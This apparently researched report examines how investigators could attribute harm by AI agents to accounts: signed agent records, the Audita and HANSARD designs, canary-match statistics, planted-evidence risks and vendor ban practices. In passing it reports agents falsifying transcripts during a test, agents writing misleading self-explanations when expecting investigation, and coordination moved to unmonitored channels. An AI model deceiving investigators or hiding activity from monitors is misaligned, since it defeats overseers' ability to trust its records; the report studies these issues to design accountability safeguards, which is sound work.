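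Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) acknowledges that websites see the intermediary but not the user behind it. One response is a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled code that stands for a user. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), it lets a website act against one account behind a shared agent. The customer could then block the marketing firm without blocking the shop. But the code can be no more reliable than the company that assigns it, and linking it to a named customer would presumably still require that company's records.

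In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a system that lets a website separate wanted from unwanted bots and limit bot traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. This would protect privacy but leave investigators with much less evidence after an incident.

### A common format for agents' records

A signed request documents a single contact with a website. To find out why an agent harassed someone, an investigator would also need its instructions and a history of its actions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a common format for recording both. A record can contain messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, its written reasoning, and system events such as the end of a session. It can also mark each part as coming from a human or an AI. A signature over the record reveals any later change.

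The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months and lists existing laws and industry rules that require similar logs. The EU's AI Act, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to log events automatically. Companies must keep those logs for at least six months and give them to the authorities on a reasoned request. A shop's customer-support agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk.

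IETF's *Verifiable Agent Conversations*, a slide deck from July 2026, correctly states that a signature "proves the signer" and not the truth of the contents. If the marketing firm invented a polite conversation and signed it, the signature would be valid. Earlier slides for an IETF meeting promised too much when they offered "cryptographic proof" that the behaviour recorded in the format was the actual behaviour.

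The format therefore distinguishes the software that made the recording from the agent whose behaviour it recorded. That helps if an independent party runs the recorder, but not if the marketing firm runs both the recorder and the agent. Birkholz and colleagues also want the format to work with transparency services, which are independent logs where anyone can add entries but nobody can change old ones. A firm that registered its records as it made them would find it harder to replace them after an accusation, but it could still register false ones from the start.

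The proposal is at an earlier stage than Web Bot Auth. Birkholz and colleagues renewed it on 31 August 2026, but it is still an individual draft that no IETF working group has adopted. IETF's *References to draft-birkholz-verifiable-agent-conversations* lists at least three other drafts that cite it, including one that would store agents' records inside vCon, a format for conversation files. These citations show interest among people who write standards, but they don't show that vendors use the proposal.

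### How Audita decides who was responsible

Even a complete and accurate record doesn't by itself show who was responsible. Du and Chen designed Audita, published in August 2026, to keep a signed record and work out responsibility from it. They designed it for groups of agents controlled by different companies, such as the planning software, vehicles and robot arms in a factory.

Each participant signs its messages with its own key. A message contains an instruction or result, the effect it is meant to have, and references to the earlier messages that prompted it. A participant that cites a message admits to having acted on it, so an investigator doesn't have to guess the connection from the timing.

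At regular intervals, the system calculates a single code from all the messages in that period and from the code for the previous period. It signs the code and publishes it to everyone involved. Changing an old message would change the code, so nobody can do it unnoticed. This also helps with the replay problem that affects watermarks. If someone presented last month's record of the shop's agent as yesterday's, it wouldn't match yesterday's code.

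After an accident, Audita works through the following steps:

1. It sets aside messages that fail verification and notes any that are missing.
2. It checks whether each command's intended effect actually happened and contributed to the harm. If a robot was locked when it received an order to move, that order can't have caused an injury.
3. It grades how much the remaining messages mattered.
4. It reruns the incident without each suspected cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls by a set amount.
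5. It checks whether each participant broke any of its duties.

The grade in step 3 is

ρ = 1 / (|X| + |W|)

Here X is a smallest set of messages that would have to change to prevent the harm, and W is a set of other messages that must stay as they were for that change to prevent it. The vertical bars mean the number of messages in each set. Suppose two controllers each order a robot to start while a worker is inside its cage, and either order would have been enough. Preventing the injury would require removing both orders, so X contains two messages, W is empty, and each controller gets a grade of ½. If only one controller had given the order, its grade would be 1. The grades measure how much each participant mattered and aren't shares of the blame, so they needn't add up to one. Failing to act can also count, such as when a supervisor should have sent a stop command but didn't.

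A high grade shows only that a participant was involved. To be culpable, the participant must also have broken a duty registered in advance. The duty must be checkable using only the participant's own signed messages and what it received. In one experiment, an agent solving maths problems had a duty to submit the answer that its own working led to. Audita doesn't accept another participant's accusation as evidence of a breach. It also labels an agent a "conduit" if the agent faithfully passed on somebody else's message.

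Du and Chen tested Audita on teams of language models solving maths problems. They measured "responsibility error", the total difference between the grades a method gave and the correct ones. A language model acting as judge had an error of 0.589, and the best existing method they tried had 0.223. Audita's error was 0.170 with access to the correct answers to the problems and 0.159 without it. On simulated robot accidents based on types found in public accident reports, its error was zero. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents where nobody was at fault, unlike the language-model judges.

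These scores partly reflect how Du and Chen defined the task. The correct grades came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita uses, and the other methods weren't designed to reproduce it. The results show that Audita applies the theory accurately, but not that a court or an abuse team would agree with its verdicts.

Whoever writes the duties also has considerable power over who gets the blame. When Du and Chen changed only the duties, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8 per cent of cases. If the furniture shop's only duty were to pass on messages accurately, it could relay an abusive one without being at fault, but it could be at fault if it had a duty to screen messages for abuse.

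### What happened when people tampered with the record

To measure how much the signatures helped, Du and Chen added the same forged messages to the signed record and to an unsigned copy of it. With the unsigned copy, the responsibility error rose to 0.365, and Audita blamed an innocent participant in all 450 tests. The forged messages didn't change the verdict when the record was signed.

That second result follows from the design, as Du and Chen note. The forged messages had no valid signatures, so Audita excluded them before assigning responsibility. The experiment confirms that this exclusion works, and the unsigned result shows how much damage forgery can do without it. But the unsigned copy had no protection, whereas vendors normally restrict who can write to their logs, so 450 out of 450 isn't an estimate of how easily someone could frame a customer in practice.

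Signatures can't prevent someone from deleting messages, so Audita reports a range instead of a single grade when a message is missing. For instance, if the missing message could have made the shop half responsible, the shop's grade might become "between 0 and ½". In 450 tests, the range always included the correct grade, and Audita always reported whose message was missing. Deleting evidence can't raise the lower end of the range for a participant whose own messages all pass verification, so a gap in the record can cast doubt on an innocent company but can't establish that it was involved.

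The most serious attackers in the study were insiders who use valid keys and make a rule-abiding participant a real cause of the harm. They did this in all 600 tests, and the innocent participant always received the maximum grade of 1. Yet Audita never found that participant culpable. It also identified the attacker in every case, by showing that the innocent participant would have mattered less if the attacker had followed the rules.

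Du and Chen then tried to use this last feature to frame an innocent participant by making a harmless departure from normal behaviour look like part of the plot. In 330 tests, Audita never blamed the innocent participant and always identified the real attacker.

Earlier definitions such as non-frameability don't cover insiders who act this way. They protect honest people from false accusations, but here the innocent party did help cause the harm. Du and Chen prove that no record, however secure, can prevent someone from manufacturing that kind of involvement. An investigator wouldn't need Audita to adopt their rule that involvement alone isn't fault.

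The rule lets some harmful conduct go without a finding of fault. An agent can fulfil all its duties and still cause an accident through an honest mistake. Du and Chen prove that when such mistakes are possible, no test based only on the record can both clear every rule-abiding participant and catch every harmful error.

### Would Audita work with commercial models?

Audita's guarantees depend on three assumptions: investigators can rerun the incident exactly, participants influence one another only through the log, and nobody steals a key. Most AI agents call commercial models on a vendor's servers, where all three are doubtful.

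To reproduce an incident exactly, investigators need the same model, the same random settings and a server that handles one request at a time. Commercial vendors process many customers' requests together, which can slightly change the calculations. Vendors also keep their most valuable models private and eventually withdraw old ones. Du and Chen used only open models from the Qwen and Llama families, running on hardware they controlled.

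For commercial models, the proposed method is to rerun the incident many times and estimate how much the risk of harm falls, so the result is a probability. If the auditor accepts a 5 per cent error rate, up to one in 20 irrelevant messages could wrongly pass as a cause, and an incident may involve many messages. The method for identifying insiders who manufactured somebody's involvement also relies on replay, so it would be less certain too. A participant who followed the rules still wouldn't be found culpable if their message were wrongly identified as a cause, because the check for a breach relies on signed messages and doesn't require a replay.

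A vendor can rerun its own model, although it may not have the customer's software or the websites as they were at the time. An outside investigator may have only a log. Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on 184 such logs from an existing benchmark, where it couldn't rerun anything or check signatures. It named the right agent in 40.8 per cent of cases, no better than language-model judges, which did so in 41.3 to 51.1 per cent.

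A vendor logs what goes into and comes out of its model, but agents can also be influenced outside that log, through websites, emails and shared files. In one test, Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the agents' coordination to channels that Audita couldn't monitor, which hid 15.7 per cent of the responsibility. Audita didn't shift the hidden share to anyone else in any of the 1,200 cases, so the gaps protected guilty participants without incriminating innocent ones.

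This is reassuring only if "innocent" means that the agent followed its rules. If the furniture shop's agent obeys a hidden instruction to harass a customer, despite a duty not to send abusive messages, the record will correctly show that the agent broke its duty and caused harm, but the shop's owner may have done nothing wrong. Audita assesses the conduct of whoever signed the messages, and Du and Chen intend its verdict to inform human and legal judgement, not replace it.

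Audita's protection against framing assumes that nobody has stolen the shop's signing key. A thief with the key could produce messages that pass every check, and Audita would treat them as the shop's own conduct. If the thief breached one of the shop's duties, Audita could find the shop culpable. Thieves have already stolen Azure OpenAI customers' API keys. Private signing keys should be harder to steal because their owners don't send them with each request, but an intruder might still reach the files or devices that hold them. A stolen signing key could harm its owner more than a stolen API key, since investigators are likely to trust a signature more than an ordinary log entry.

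Ramil and colleagues propose an identity system that links an agent's actions to a responsible person through a signed, time-limited authorisation. The time limit would restrict how long a thief could misuse the authorisation. But they treat the theft of an employee's credentials as a separate problem, so their system doesn't solve it either.

Audita also works only if the parties have joined it beforehand. Companies sharing a factory or an online marketplace could make joining a condition of taking part. In the harassment case, the customer has no signing key, the marketing firm has no reason to submit an honest record, and nobody has registered the duties of either company's agent. The harm itself may not qualify either, because Audita requires a definite moment at which something went wrong. Du and Chen exclude harm that builds up gradually without ever crossing a threshold, and a series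 of messages that each apply slightly more pressure could cause harm of that kind.

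## How likely is a matched account to be the right one?

A search with a low error rate can still match far more innocent accounts than guilty ones, because a vendor may have to check thousands of innocent sessions to find the one that did the harm. An innocent account can match by coincidence or because somebody planted the marker. Further matches make coincidence less likely, but they may not make planting any less likely.

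### Why most matches can be wrong

Take an illustrative case in which 10,000 sessions were active at a vendor during the search window and one was guilty, meaning that it produced the harm under investigation. The number of sessions is hypothetical, but the error rates come from the canary tests on conversations by Chocron and colleagues. At their main setting, the search matched 96.4 per cent of marked sessions and 1.5 per cent of unmarked ones. It would therefore match about 150 of the 9,999 innocent sessions, and probably the guilty one too. The chance that a given match is the guilty session is

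0.964 / (0.964 + 150) ≈ 0.6 per cent

The 1.5 per cent is the chance that an innocent session matches. It is easily misread as the chance that a matched account is innocent, but in this example more than 99 per cent of matched sessions are innocent.

The result depends on the base rate, which is the share of sessions that are guilty before anyone searches, and on the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a match is if the session is guilty than if it is innocent. Here it is 0.964 / 0.015, or about 64. An investigator can combine the two with a simple rule:

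odds of guilt after the match = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds start at 1 to 9,999, and a ratio of 64 improves them only to about 1 to 156. The stricter setting has a ratio of 395, but the odds are still only about 1 to 25. A second test with the same error rates helps much more, provided its mistakes are independent of the first test's.

| | Main setting | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
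| Guilty sessions that match | 96.4% | 79% |
| Innocent sessions that match | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| Innocent matches after one test | About 150 | About 20 |
| Chance that a match is right | 0.6% | 3.8% |
| Innocent matches after two independent tests | About 2 | 0.04 |
| Chance that a double match is right | 29% | 94% |
| Chance that the guilty session passes both tests | 93% | 62% |

Two strict tests would make a match fairly convincing, but they would miss the session responsible in 38 per cent of cases. Narrowing the search window makes a match more convincing without causing those misses. If only 100 sessions had been active, a single match would be right 39 per cent of the time at the main setting and 80 per cent at the stricter one.

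The search is still useful, because reducing 10,000 sessions to 150 or 20 makes an abuse team's review much easier. The calculation also treats all matches alike, although a session containing all five planted signals is stronger evidence than one containing three. But if a vendor suspended every matched account, most of the suspended customers would be innocent.

### When a second test adds little

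Two tests are independent only if an innocent session that passes one is no more likely than any other innocent session to pass the other. This condition often fails. A caller whose anger triggered the first search may well trigger a search for blunt language too, and a classifier that misclassifies a customer's style once will probably do so again.

Chocron and colleagues tried to choose signals that occur about equally often. They acknowledge that this doesn't determine how often the signals occur together, so they rely on measurements rather than a general mathematical claim.

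The effect can be large. Suppose each innocent session that passed the first strict test had a 20 per cent chance of passing the second, instead of 0.2 per cent. About four innocent sessions would then pass both, and the chance that a double match was right would fall from 94 to about 13 per cent.

Investigators can also lose independence by relying on one another. When antivirus companies copied one another's verdicts on Kaspersky's harmless test files, their agreement was weak evidence. *Honing Cyber Attribution*, an article about attacks between states, warns that false positives can lead to circular reasoning. For example, a vendor that wrongly blamed an account might add the account's habits to a profile of the attacker, then treat the account's resemblance to that profile as further evidence.

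### When the guilty session is somewhere else

The calculation above assumes that the guilty session is in the vendor's log, but the authority asks every participating vendor to search. If five vendors each had 10,000 active sessions and used the stricter setting, they would find about 100 innocent matches in total. If one vendor's log held the guilty session, every match at the other four would be false, and if the harmful agent ran on its owner's hardware, every match at all five would be false.

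A single vendor can't tell from its own results whether the agent used it or another vendor, because some account will top the ranked list either way. The base rate must therefore include the chance that the agent used this vendor. If that chance is only one in ten, a double match at the stricter setting is right about 61 per cent of the time, rather than 94.

Evidence about the model, such as a fingerprint or a text watermark, could help here by showing which vendor's log is worth searching.

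### What if someone planted the marker?

A random six-character reference code of capital letters and digits has 36⁶, or about 2.2 billion, possible values. Even if every innocent session contained a random code in the same format, the chance that any of the 9,999 matched would be about one in 218,000. But if somebody had passed the code to the furniture shop's agent, the shop's session would match just as reliably as the guilty one.

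A match favours guilt over planting only if a guilty session is more likely to match than a framed one. When someone can copy the marker perfectly, both kinds of session are equally likely to match, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the match doesn't change the odds of guilt versus planting.

The next table illustrates this with the stricter error rates. It assumes each session starts with a one in 10,000 chance of being guilty and a one in 100,000 chance that someone has planted the markers in it. The last two rows add a different kind of evidence, the model's output in the vendor's log. They assume a reviewer would find the abusive messages in 90 per cent of guilty sessions and 0.1 per cent of innocent ones. All these numbers are hypothetical except the match rates.

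| Evidence | Guilty | Coincidence | Planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| One match | 3.8% | 95.8% | 0.4% |
| Two independent matches | 85.9% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| Three independent matches | 90.9% | Under 0.1% | 9.1% |
| One match, and the abusive messages in the output | 97.3% | 2.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Two matches, but no abusive messages in the output | 37.9% | 24.3% | 37.9% |

The third match almost eliminates coincidence, but further matches can't raise the chance of guilt above 91 per cent, because guilt began ten times as likely as planting and copied markers can't change that ratio. A single match supported by the output is stronger evidence of guilt than several matches alone, because the output counts against both coincidence and planting.

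This works only if the person who planted the marker couldn't also control the output. Someone who can only place a code where the shop's agent will read it may not be able to make the agent write abuse, but someone who has stolen the shop's API key can. Investigators therefore need to consider what a suspected framer could access before deciding how much weight to give a piece of evidence.

Forgery tests can provide measured likelihood ratios. In the behavioural watermark tests by Ji and colleagues, sequences copied from the victim's steps passed almost as often as genuine ones, so the likelihood ratio between a genuine record and a copied one is close to 1. Forgeries with new actions rarely passed the strongest version of the watermark, so a match with that version would be good evidence against that kind of forgery.

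Nobody has a reliable figure for how often planting happens. Kevin Mandia, then head of Mandiant, suggested at a conference that states avoid false flags because they don't want everyone using them (SC Media, *Nation-state actors not keen on false flag cyberattacks*). Olympic Destroyer shows that at least one state has used one anyway, and a business rival or a guilty customer may have no such reason to hold back. The table's figure of one in 100,000 could be far too high or far too low, so a vendor should check whether its conclusion holds across a range of values.

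### Rid and Buchanan's levels of attribution

Analysts of cyberattacks usually face these problems without measured error rates. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides the analysts' work into three levels. At the tactical level, they establish how an intrusion happened. At the operational level, they compare competing explanations to work out what kind of attack and attacker they are dealing with. At the strategic level, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow as the questions move further from the technical evidence.

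A canary match is evidence at the tactical level, so even a near-certain match doesn't answer the other questions. Securelist likewise writes that technical attribution isn't aimed at "pointing to a door that law enforcement can then kick down".

Rid and Buchanan recommend using a broad range of sources, which they call a wide "aperture". In 1998, investigators discovered Moonlight Maze, a series of break-ins at US government agencies, defence contractors and universities. They combined the digital traces with intercepted communications and reports from human informants, and checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. An attacker who wanted to frame another country would have had to falsify all these sources.

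Several clues from one source offer less protection. Kaspersky found three signs of Spanish-speaking authors behind the Careto malware: web addresses that imitated Spanish newspapers, computers with Spanish settings, and slang that a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Rid and Buchanan consider such language clues useful but relatively easy to fake. One person who knew Spanish well could have faked all three.

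The main weakness of their approach is that it doesn't say how much each clue should count or when the evidence is sufficient. They leave governments to decide when it is sufficient. They also say that no technical routine can "formalise, calculate, quantify, or fully automate attribution", and warn that mathematical formalism can imply more precision than the evidence supports.

They have good reason to avoid a fixed formula, because cases differ and every analyst they interviewed was sceptical of checklists. Their warning also applies to the table on planting, and an investigator shouldn't report 90.9 per cent as a finding when the starting odds are guesses. But a vendor that automatically searches thousands of sessions needs to know how many innocent matches to expect, and it can't work that out from experience alone.

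Rid and Buchanan also think that only states can gather a wide enough range of evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty, though they note that companies publish the most useful and detailed reports.

### Confidence levels

US intelligence agencies use standard terms to report how certain they are. ODNI, the office that oversees them, says on its *Cyber Threat Framework* page that their 2018 guide to cyber attribution offers a simple scheme for describing who was responsible when information is incomplete or contradictory. That September, an intelligence official named Richberg told C4ISRNET that analysts without direct evidence can point to similar past actions, a plausible motive or the political context, but may then have only moderate confidence (*Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US*, 2018).

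ODNI's *ICD 203*, the US intelligence agencies' rules for analysis, separates likelihood from confidence. Likelihood runs from remote to nearly certain. Confidence describes the basis for the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the sources. The security company Sophos adapts these rules in its *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, where high confidence requires good sources, few gaps and a low potential for deception. Several matches on a marker that anyone could copy wouldn't meet that standard.

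The agencies' own university severely criticised the system in a 2019 paper released five years later (National Intelligence University, 2024). According to the paper, organisations define the levels differently, analysts seem to choose "moderate" by default, and senior readers don't understand the difference between likelihood and confidence. The same factors also affect both, so some combinations make no sense, such as a low-confidence forecast that one country will "almost certainly" invade another.

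A vendor could easily make the same mistake by calculating a 94 per cent chance of guilt from two matches and then adding "low confidence" because someone might have planted the markers. The reader wouldn't know which statement to believe. The vendor should include the chance of planting in the calculation, which would lower the percentage.

One reply to this criticism is to keep confidence but define it better. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser propose splitting it into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions differ, and how much new information could change the judgement. The last part is particularly useful to a vendor. If a reviewer could read the model's output within an hour and might reverse the conclusion, it makes sense to wait for that review before closing the account.

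Numbers might also reduce the confusion, although people generally prefer to express uncertainty in words, as Dhami (2018) notes in *Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis*. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving each judgement a percentage, along with a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, but later dropped the experiment.

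Dark Reading's *How to Identify a Cyber Adversary* reports disagreement over whether terms for the likelihood of an event should be used to assign responsibility for something that has already happened. The calculations above also apply to past events, because the uncertainty is about what the investigator knows. Stiftung Neue Verantwortung's *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations* found that when states publicly attributed cyber operations, they gave a level of confidence or likelihood in only a few cases.

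### Analysis of competing hypotheses

Another method is analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists every plausible explanation, including unwelcome ones, checks each piece of evidence against each explanation, and prefers the explanation that conflicts with the least evidence. Qintel's *From Chatter to Chain of Custody* recommends including a copycat and a false flag among the explanations. The security company TrendAI, in *Threat Attribution Framework*, also uses this method as a check, because any attacker can copy a single clue.

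In the furniture shop's case, the analysis might look like this:

| Evidence | The shop's agent did it | Coincidence | Someone planted the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reference code is in the shop's session | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| A second code from the same reply is there too | Fits | Conflicts | Fits |
| The output contains no abusive messages | Conflicts | Fits | Fits |

The two codes make coincidence less likely, but only the output helps an analyst decide between guilt and planted evidence. Collecting more codes would not help with that decision.

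Counting conflicts gives weak and strong evidence the same weight and can count related clues twice. Qintel addresses this by requiring two or more independent lines of evidence, such as infrastructure and malware, while the alternative explanations become weaker. But investigators have to check that the lines are independent. In the Turla case, infrastructure and malware could both have pointed to Iran, because Turla had got both from the same Iranian group.

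A harder problem is that a claim that evidence was planted may be impossible to disprove, because the shop's owner can make it about any evidence that points to the shop. The practitioner's guide *False Flag Analysis* warns against assuming that every inconsistency is deception, and tells analysts to first list ordinary explanations, such as shared tools.

The best reply is to make the accusation specific enough to disprove. If a rival planted the reference code, as the shop says, the rival must have obtained the authority's reply and had some way to get the code to the shop's agent. The vendor can check when the code reached the session and in which message or web page. The shop's explanation fails if the code arrived in the authority's own reply to the harmful agent, but if it came in an unrelated message from a stranger, the vendor has a reason to investigate the stranger.

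## What should be established before an account is suspended or a person named?

How sure a vendor should be before acting on an account depends on the action. A private warning does little harm to an innocent customer, but a suspension can stop a company from working, and a public accusation can damage a person's reputation for years. The protocol of Chocron and colleagues allows a vendor to warn, slow down or suspend a matched account, or report it to the authority. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) lists a similar range of penalties, from warnings to termination. OpenAI has also published descriptions of networks it banned.

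### Why the required proof should rise with the harm

Let *p* be the chance that the account is responsible, *H* the further harm that the action would prevent if it is, and *E* the harm to the owner if it isn't. On average, acting does less harm than waiting if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *E*, or equivalently *p* > *E* / (*E* + *H*)

If banning an innocent customer would do nine times as much harm as leaving a guilty one alone, the vendor should be more than 90 per cent sure before it bans anyone. If pausing the account for a few hours would do only a ninth as much harm as it might prevent, being more than 10 per cent sure is enough. Nobody can measure *E* and *H* precisely, but the rule shows why a single threshold can't suit every action. In the earlier example with 10,000 sessions, a single match at the stricter canary setting was right only 3.8 per cent of the time, which wouldn't justify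 even a pause.

*E* also depends on how easily the vendor can undo a mistake. The company Belo got its access to Claude back after 15 hours, but a vendor can't take back a police report in the same way. For a similar reason, courts require more proof for a criminal conviction than for an award of damages.

Applied to a vendor's options, this reasoning suggests a scale like the following:

| Action | What a mistake costs an innocent customer | What the vendor should establish first |
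|---|---|---|
| Private warning | Worry, and time spent checking | A credible complaint or a match |
| Pause of one session or tool | Hours of interrupted work | Signs that serious harm is continuing and that this session may be causing it |
| Suspension of the account | Loss of the whole service until someone corrects the mistake | A reviewer has found the harmful output in the log |
| Permanent ban | Loss of the service, and perhaps of data | The reviewer has also looked for a stolen key, malware or hidden instructions, and has considered the owner's reply |
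| Report to the police | An investigation that the vendor can't call off | The same as for a ban, with any remaining doubts stated in the report |
| Public naming | Damage that a correction may not repair | Evidence about the person as well as the account, confirmed by another organisation |

The order isn't fixed. A warning alerts a guilty operator to the vendor's investigation, so it may be a poor first step if the operator could destroy evidence or switch vendors. If an agent's messages suggest that someone's life is in danger, *H* is so large that the vendor should call the police on weaker evidence. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065*, 2022) requires hosting services to notify the authorities when they suspect serious crimes that threaten life or safety.

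### Acting while the harm continues

The case for acting fast is that a careful investigation may finish after the damage is done. Chocron and colleagues accept that existing methods can solve individual cases, but they worry that each case needs a separate investigation across several organisations, while agents can cause incidents at machine speed. They compare this with reports of software flaws, which rose by 263 per cent between 2020 and 2025. The US standards agency NIST analysed a record of nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025 and still fell further behind. The comparison shows that a growing caseload can overwhelm careful manual work, but it provides little evidence of how often agents do serious harm.

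Fast automatic penalties also help someone who wants to frame a customer, as happened to players banned from Call of Duty. The usual compromise is a reversible hold followed by a review. The hold stops the harm without deciding who is to blame. Once it is in place, a ban would prevent much less additional harm, so a ban requires stronger proof and can't be justified by the same urgency.

A hold does less damage if it covers only the activity under suspicion. In November 2026, Google disabled the whole account of a developer who was trying to use Antigravity, its coding tool. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Google restored the account within a day and said the ban was a mistake by its hijacking protection and had "nothing to do with AI usage". For misuse of its AI tools, Google says it normally warns the user first and then disables only the service concerned.

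Another developer complained that weekend that a freeze on his Google Payments account had stopped his advertising income and suspended his channel from YouTube's revenue programme. Even a narrow freeze can disrupt other services that depend on the frozen one.

A hold is reversible in practice only if someone reviews it soon. The developer who lost his Google account had a post seen by millions and could directly contact someone at Google DeepMind, whereas most people would have had only the appeal form.

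### Safeguards for attribution requests

Chocron and colleagues want attribution requests limited to authorised parties and logged, and they want each match reviewed by the vendor's abuse team or through a legal process before anyone acts on it. Vendors and authorities should choose the matching threshold according to the consequences of a false match.

In the tests on conversations, the stricter setting wrongly matched far fewer innocent sessions than the main setting but missed more of the marked sessions. The main setting may be acceptable if the vendor only wants a list of sessions to review, though reviewers would read more innocent customers' conversations. The vendor needs the stricter setting if it intends to pause accounts before the review.

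At ten minutes each, reviewing the 11.4 million accounts that Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026 would take 1.9 million hours, or about 1,900 people working full time for those six months. Reviewing every attribution request by hand is probably much more realistic, because these requests start with an outside authority and may be far fewer. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 794 government requests for user data in the same period. Those were ordinary data requests, however, and the number could grow if attribution became easy.

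The protocol also keeps each request secret from the operator. This makes sense while the authority is investigating, because a guilty operator who knew of the request could react. After a suspension, secrecy mainly harms innocent operators. The furniture shop can't explain that a stranger sent its agent the reference code if it never learns that the code led to the suspension. The safeguards that Chocron and colleagues list don't include a right of reply.

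### *HANSARD* and the suspects' own records

*HANSARD*, a design for multi-agent systems published in August 2026, starts from the premise that "the record is produced by the suspects". An agent that expects an investigation may write innocent-sounding explanations for its actions, and whoever runs part of the logging system may help hide what happened.

The design therefore puts the recording outside the agents' reach. Separate programs called witnesses record five kinds of event:

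- calls to a model
- calls to a tool
- messages between agents
- changes to stored memory
- tasks that one agent hands to another

An agent can hardly do anything without passing one of these points. The witnesses aren't agents, so they don't follow instructions in the text they record, and they keep their signing keys in protected hardware.

Each witness numbers its entries. If a record goes from entry 41 to entry 43, investigators know that entry 42 is missing, even if they can't recover it. A signature alone wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that nobody has changed the entries that remain. But the numbering covers only channels that have a witness, so an agent that sends a message by another route leaves no gap.

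Investigators record an agent's explanation of its own behaviour but can't use it as evidence of what caused the harm. This rule is sensible, given that OpenAI's agents falsified parts of some transcripts during the test that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

Before the system starts running, its operator signs and publishes a "readiness profile". It lists the channels that have witnesses, those known to have none, how long the operator will keep the records and what will trigger an alarm. A court could later use the profile to distinguish evidence that nobody had planned to collect from evidence that has disappeared.

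Some alarms work while the agents are running. They don't show who is at fault, but they can lead to the kind of narrow hold described above, such as stopping a single action until a person approves it or isolating a suspicious piece of stored memory.

After an incident, investigators replay the recorded events many times with one event or agent removed. If the harm becomes much less likely, what they removed was probably a cause. This simple test fails if a backup agent steps in whenever the main one stops, because removing either of them alone prevents nothing. *HANSARD* deals with this by keeping the backup agent to what it actually did, which was nothing, and then removing the main one. It also calculates how much of the harm came from the combination of agents:

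residual = (effect of removing all the agents − sum of the effects of removing each one alone) / effect of removing all the agents

In the backup example, removing both agents prevents the harm but removing only one doesn't, so the residual is (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If two agents work in sequence and removing either one prevents the harm, the residual is (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A value near 1 suggests that the system as a whole did something that no individual agent seems to have caused.

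### What each tier of evidence allows

*HANSARD* limits what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have:

| Tier | Evidence | What investigators may claim |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story based on the log | A hypothesis, which doesn't count as evidence |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that nobody has altered it or left out entries | What the record contains, and advice on fixing the problem |
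| E2 | E1, plus replays with a stated margin of error | What caused the harm |
| E3 | E2, confirmed by independent witnesses in separately controlled systems | Which person or organisation was behind the agent |

The designers expect most real investigations to reach only E1, because that evidence is easy to collect. They write that using it to name someone is how such systems "produce high-confidence misattributions". If investigators find no cause in the replays, they may report only that they found none within the limits of their search, and may not declare anyone innocent.

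The highest tier a finding can reach depends on preparations made before the incident. Without sealed recording, no finding can rise above E0. With witnesses and replay records, investigators can reach E2. To reach E3, the organisations involved must already have agreed to support one another's investigations. Each would regularly publish short codes calculated from its log and disclose the log's contents only under legal process. Investigators could then use the codes to check whether the disclosed entries were genuine.

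In the harassment case, a canary match in an ordinary vendor log would be E0, because no witness sealed the record. The vendor could use the match to decide where to look, but not to name the furniture shop. If the shop's vendor and the victim's web host both had witnesses, their records could confirm each other, and someone who controlled only one of them would find it much harder to frame the shop.

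The rule can also be too strict. Nothing suggests that OpenAI or Hugging Face had sealed recording of this kind, so the tiers would probably have limited their findings to E0. Yet matching records at the two companies and OpenAI's admission make that identification very convincing. E3 also does not rule out every mistake. If a thief used the shop's key, two honest organisations could both record the shop's account as the source. *HANSARD* asks investigators to consider what the person or organisation could have foreseen and controlled, but leaves the verdict to others.

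The designers describe it as "an architecture, not a system" and report no tests. They acknowledge that replay may not work with commercial models that change without notice, in which case investigators shouldn't claim E2. Companies often run duplicate agents for reliability, and these could set off alarms meant for agents that are hiding a culprit. Nobody has established whether a busy service could afford to record at all five points. For now, the tiers are most useful for deciding what investigators shouldn't claim.

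### How OpenAI and Anthropic treat accounts

OpenAI looks for violations with classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and comparisons with known illegal images. It also accepts outside reports, and its staff "may review" what these methods flag. When choosing a penalty, it considers how serious the violation is and whether the user has broken the rules before.

Anthropic uses specially trained or prompted versions of Claude to check conversations as they happen, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). Both companies describe how they find prohibited content in their own services, but these documents don't explain how they would link harm seen elsewhere to an account, or how certain they must be before banning it.

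OpenAI says it "may notify" a user of the reasons for a penalty. The user can appeal, and OpenAI promises to reverse the penalty if the appeal succeeds. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* directs banned users to an appeal form that they must log in to reach. People with banned Free, Pro, Max or Ultra accounts can still export their data, which makes a mistaken ban less damaging.

Anthropic's published totals give some idea of the scale:

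| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 100 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 5.1 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 3.6 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 3.5 |

The first row is from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025) and the second from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025). The January 2026 and July 2026 editions of the same page give the totals for the other two periods. The number of appeals in late 2025 comes from *Public Data. Public Sources* by No AI Lockout, a campaign site that reproduces Anthropic's figures.

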